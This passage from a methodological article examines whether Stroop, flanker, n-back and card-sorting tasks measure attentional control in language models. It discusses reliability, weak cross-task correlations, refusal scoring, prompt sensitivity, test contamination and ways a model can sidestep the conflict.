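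Low reliability also lowers the correlation between tasks. If the Stroop and flanker tasks measured the same ability, the first group's response-time scores could correlate at only about √(.60 × .40) = .49. The actual correlation, across both groups, was .14, or .25 after correcting for reliability. The error scores, which are closer to what testers get from models, correlated at −.01.

The human tasks therefore offer little evidence of a single ability to ignore distractions. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* notes that several research groups have found low reliability or weak correlations in such tests. Better tests may help. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes a flanker task and a combined Simon and Stroop task with an added step that encouraged people to process the conflicting information.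 Both gave reliable scores for individuals in fewer than 100 trials.

Models may be easier to rank than students because they differ so much. In the flanker comparison by de Langis and colleagues, the congruity effect ranged from 0.9 to 47.3 points. *CogBattery* also found high consistency between parts or versions of its tests, from .87 to nearly 1 on 12 of its 13 tasks. But those figures describe overall task scores, not congruity effects, and a ranking that is consistent between two halves of a test could still change if the instructions were reworded. A useful retest of a model would change the wording as well as the items, because sending the same prompts again with random word choice switched off would give nearly perfect reliability but show very little.

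### Do models' scores agree across tasks?

If models have something like an ability to control attention, a model that does well on the Stroop and go/no-go tasks should also do well on the flanker task. To test this, *CogBattery* sorted its 13 tasks into five groups by what psychologists designed them to measure. Stroop, flanker and go/no-go formed the cognitive control group. The other four groups covered working memory, episodic memory (memory for events and lists), social reasoning and judgments of one's own accuracy.

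The experimenters left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task. They first used the family's general level on the other 12 tasks, then added its average on the other tasks in the same group (for a flanker score, the Stroop and go/no-go tasks). Adding this average reduced the prediction error by 3%, with a 95% interval from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction.

Even that small gain could be due to chance, since 14.6% of the 600,600 ways to sort the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes did at least as well. The experimenters also simulated scores in which tasks from the same group agreed about as much as they do in people. In 97 of 100 simulations, at most 5% of random groupings did as well as the grouping from psychology. The method would therefore probably have found groups as distinct as the human ones, though weaker groups could still exist.

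Most of the agreement between tasks was more general. One dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in the models' scores and had a correlation of .80 with the logarithm of model size. Removing the effect of size from every task reduced the share to 27%, so size explains only part of the agreement. Still, a model's Stroop score may reflect its overall capability more than any special ability to ignore words.

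This result is problematic as evidence about distraction because the main analysis gave each model one Stroop score, the average of its accuracy on congruent and incongruent trials. A model with 100% accuracy on congruent trials and 60% on incongruent trials gets the same score as one with 80% on both, although the congruity effect is 40 points for the first model and zero for the second. The experimenters repeated the analysis with measures such as the congruity effect and again found no reliable benefit from the groups. But two thirds of the models had failed even the congruent flanker trials, so their flanker effects were nearly meaningless. A fairer test would include only models that can do both tasks when the trials contain no conflict.

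#### Memory and control

The evidence on unrelated tasks is also mixed. De Langis and colleagues compared memory with control in six open-weight models. All six could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. When the models had to check equations between the items they were remembering, they scored 92% to 99%, compared with about 53% for people.

The same models did badly on the flanker task and on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. In the card task, a person must work out from feedback whether to sort by number, colour or shape, and notice when the rule changes. Healthy adults sort about 77% of the cards correctly. The six models sorted between 12% and 52% correctly, depending on the model and the prompt. De Langis and colleagues conclude that a large memory does not give models better control, and report that they did not find the correlation between memory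 and control seen in people.

Six models are too few to establish that there is no relation. With six, a correlation has to exceed about .81 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed one of .5 or .6. In *CogBattery*'s larger panel, scores on digit span and the Stroop task correlated at .44, compared with .06 in a human sample. Larger models tend to do better on both tasks, which may explain the higher correlation. If so, the two tests may not measure separate abilities in models as well as they do in people.

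The errors on the card-sorting task are another reason to doubt that the scores measure selective attention. People who do badly on this task often keep using the old rule after it has changed, which is why it is used to test flexibility. The models rarely did this. With the basic prompt, 2% to 9% of their answers followed the old rule, while 60% to 81% were wrong in some other way. The models mostly failed to learn a rule in the first place, so their low scores don't show that they were inflexible.

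### Predicting leakage elsewhere

A company that uses a model as a judge wants to know whether a Stroop or flanker score predicts leakage in its own task. No published study seems to have tested this.

GPT-4o was among the large models that solved the single-word Stroop task in the image tests by Luo and colleagues. But when it judged pairs of explanations in a study by Marioriyad and colleagues, it chose an explanation 30 points more often if the label had a newer date. This shows that irrelevant labels can still strongly influence a model with a perfect Stroop score. Nobody had told GPT-4o to ignore the date, though, so the result isn't clear evidence that it fails to ignore what it is told to ignore.

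A proper test would measure both kinds of leakage in a few dozen models, with the same sort of instruction to ignore the irrelevant property. It would also have to allow for general capability. Suppose that Stroop accuracy and resistance to date labels correlate at .50 across models, but each also correlates at .70 with model size. The correlation that remains after allowing for size is

(.50 − .70 × .70) / (1 − .70²) = .02.

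The Stroop score would then be almost useless for choosing between two models of the same size. It would help a company choose between a small model and a large one, but the company could learn as much from the number of parameters.

### Other reasons for a bad score

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) shows how easily a tester can conclude that a model's ability is limited when the model is doing the wrong task. An earlier study had concluded that GPT-3.5 could hold about three items in working memory, much like a person, because its performance fell sharply when it had to compare each letter with the one three places back (the 3-back task) instead of the one just before it (the 1-back task).

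Hu and Lewis had each model name the letter it was using for the comparison, so they could see which task it was performing. Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter every time in the 1-back task but only 9% of the time in the 2-back task, where it nearly always named the letter one place back and so was still performing the 1-back task. Gemma 2 27B started each series of 24 letters performing the 2-back task correctly but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. When the experimenters wrote 1-back errors into its earlier answers, it became more likely to continue making them. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time in the 2-back task and 57% of the time even in the 10-back task.

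The same approach would work for the flanker task if the model named the target instead of pressing an imaginary key. In the row V B C X F, "C" is right, "B" means the model is one place off, and "V" suggests it is using the first letter. For the text version of the Stroop task, the tester can reverse the instruction and ask for the word. A model that reports the word under both instructions is not responding to the difference between them.

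It is harder to separate misunderstanding from a failure of control. A model could identify the 2-back task correctly and still slip into the easier one, as a distracted person might. Qwen 1.5 14B seems to have misunderstood the task, since it could not give two correct answers in a row within ten short practice sequences, even with feedback after each answer. In the Stroop task, neutral trials can help distinguish the two. If a model reports the label when TABLE is labelled "green" but reports the word when RED is labelled "green", it can find the right property and fails only when the word and label conflict.

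#### Demands that have nothing to do with attention

A test can also require skills besides the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) argue that such extra demands hide the abilities of smaller models. In the letter flanker task, for example, a small model may fail to apply the A and L rule.

*CogBattery* includes an example from a task that does not measure attention. Models answered general-knowledge questions and stated how confident they were. The experimenters then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where .50 means that confidence is uninformative. In 41 models, the figure was .57 for stated confidence and .76 for the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' accuracy that their stated confidence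 did not convey.

Betting was even less informative, since 37 of the 54 models in another task placed the same bet on every item. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7% of the items correctly but always chose the low bet. When the experimenters named the bets A and B and swapped which letter meant the high one, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. Much of the apparent extreme caution or confidence was a preference for a label. For the same reason, a flanker test with an A and L rule should swap the two keys in half of its trials.

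Checks for poor vision or merged letters should use the same fonts, colours and row lengths as the main test. Giving the same model both a text and an image version can also help find the cause of errors. De Langis and colleagues gave the card-sorting task to six models as text and to two others as images, and neither format had a clear advantage. Because the models differed, the comparison cannot show how much poor vision contributed to the errors on the images.

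#### Refusals and withdrawn answers

DeepSeek-R1's results show how much the scoring of refusals can matter. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 items across six tasks, including a 60-item test of selective attention. In five of the tasks, models had to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. R1 got every item right on the attention task and three others, but it withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers. If Cacioli had counted withdrawn answers as errors, R1's attention score would have fallen from 100% to below 10%.

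In the sixth task, a model could decline a question for a quarter of the credit. R1 declined 98.6% of the questions, so its score of .253 mostly reflects how often it declined rather than a lack of ability. A model that declines this often may be useless to the shop, but better attention would not fix the problem.

In a conflict test, refusals matter most if they are more common on one kind of trial. Suppose a model gets 96 of 100 congruent trials right and 86 of 100 incongruent ones, with four wrong answers on each kind and ten refusals on the incongruent trials. If refusals count as errors, the congruity effect is 10 points. If the tester leaves them out, accuracy on incongruent trials is 86 out of 90, or 95.6%, and the effect is only 0.4 points. Neither figure is enough alone, and a two-stage analysis, like the one suggested for the filtering test, avoids choosing between them.

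Prompt wording affects all these explanations. Qwen2-VL's ink-naming score ranged from 24% to 97% across nine prompts, with the same weights and images. Averaging over many variants, as de Langis and colleagues did, is better than relying on one prompt, but an average can combine instructions the model understood with others it did not. The tester could first select the wordings with which the model does well on neutral trials, then use all of them for the conflict trials. The choice must not depend on the incongruent trials, because picking the wordings that work best there would make the congruity effect look too small.

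### Other reasons for a good score

A model may do well on a famous test because its training data contained the test. *CogBattery* reused published materials and did not check whether the models had seen them in training. Hu and Lewis mention memorisation as a particular risk for tests based on short stories, where a model may reproduce an answer from its training data.

Writing new items helps little with the Stroop task, because seven colours allow only 49 combinations of word and ink. A model could also have learned a rule from descriptions of the test, such as always answering with the ink colour. It would then really be able to name inks, but the rule might not help it with other tasks.

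The tester could disguise the conflict instead. For example, a stock list might include a box labelled SCREWS that holds nails, and the model would have to report the contents. If a model shows no congruity effect with colour words but a large one with boxes, familiarity with the Stroop task is a likely reason for the difference. The two tasks would have to be equally easy on trials where the word matches the answer, because otherwise difficulty could also explain the difference.

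#### Getting around the conflict

A model that can run code could solve the letter flanker task by writing a program that prints the middle character of each row, which would give the right answer whatever the flankers were. A person could similarly cover the flankers with two fingers. Both methods are sensible, but a perfect score would then reflect the choice of method more than the ability to ignore distracting letters.

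Written reasoning can have the same effect. Once a model has listed the letters and written that the third one is C, it only has to look up the key for C. This may be why reasoning nearly removed the congruity effect in the models that de Langis and colleagues tested. Reasoning did not help Llama 3.1 8B with card sorting. With the instructions that people receive, its reasoning variant got 14% of the cards right and the ordinary version got 31%. With more detailed instructions, the two did about equally well. The models often did not finish reasoning within 30,000 tokens on this task.

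A model can get around the conflict only when it can copy out the relevant part of the input, and it cannot copy out the opinion in a review. A company should therefore not expect a good flanker score achieved with reasoning or code to predict low leakage from formality. A tester can run the same items with tools and reasoning switched off to measure how much of the score depends on them.

### What a controlled comparison can establish

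A task borrowed from psychology can be useful even if it does not measure attention. With careful materials and enough trials, a controlled comparison shows whether the property the model was told to ignore affected its answers. That conclusion does not depend on a theory of attention or on models resembling people.

The result is still leakage if one of the rival explanations is correct. This includes cases where the word determines a model's answer because the model misinterpreted the task as reading the word, and cases where a formal style makes it refuse more often. The explanation matters for what to do next, since a clearer prompt may correct a misunderstanding but will not improve a model's ability to perceive images.

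Broader claims need more evidence:

| Claim | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The word affects this model's answers to these items | None beyond a sound comparison |
| The model cannot ignore the word when told to | The same result with many clear instructions, and success on neutral trials and the reversed task |
| The model is easily distracted in general | Agreement between conflict tests, swap tests and filtering tests, after allowing for general capability |
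| Transformers lack a mechanism for control | The same failure despite suitable training, and success after a change to the architecture |

The second claim was wrong for Qwen2-VL, which seemed unable to ignore the word until the experimenters found a better prompt. *CogBattery* does not yet support the third, because its cognitive control tasks predicted one another no better than tasks from other groups did. Patel and colleagues make the fourth claim and also suggest that the missing control may limit how well AI can learn to cope with conflict. Lists of coloured words cannot test that prediction, because it concerns behaviour outside the Stroop task.

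*CogBattery* recommends separating measurements of behaviour from interpretations in terms of mental abilities, and treats names such as "cognitive control" as descriptions of where its tasks came from. Following this advice, a researcher could report a Stroop result by giving the prompt and stating that the model answered with the word on 38% of incongruent trials. A reader who saw only "attention score: 62%" couldn't tell whether the model had answered with the word, refused to answer or misread the colours.
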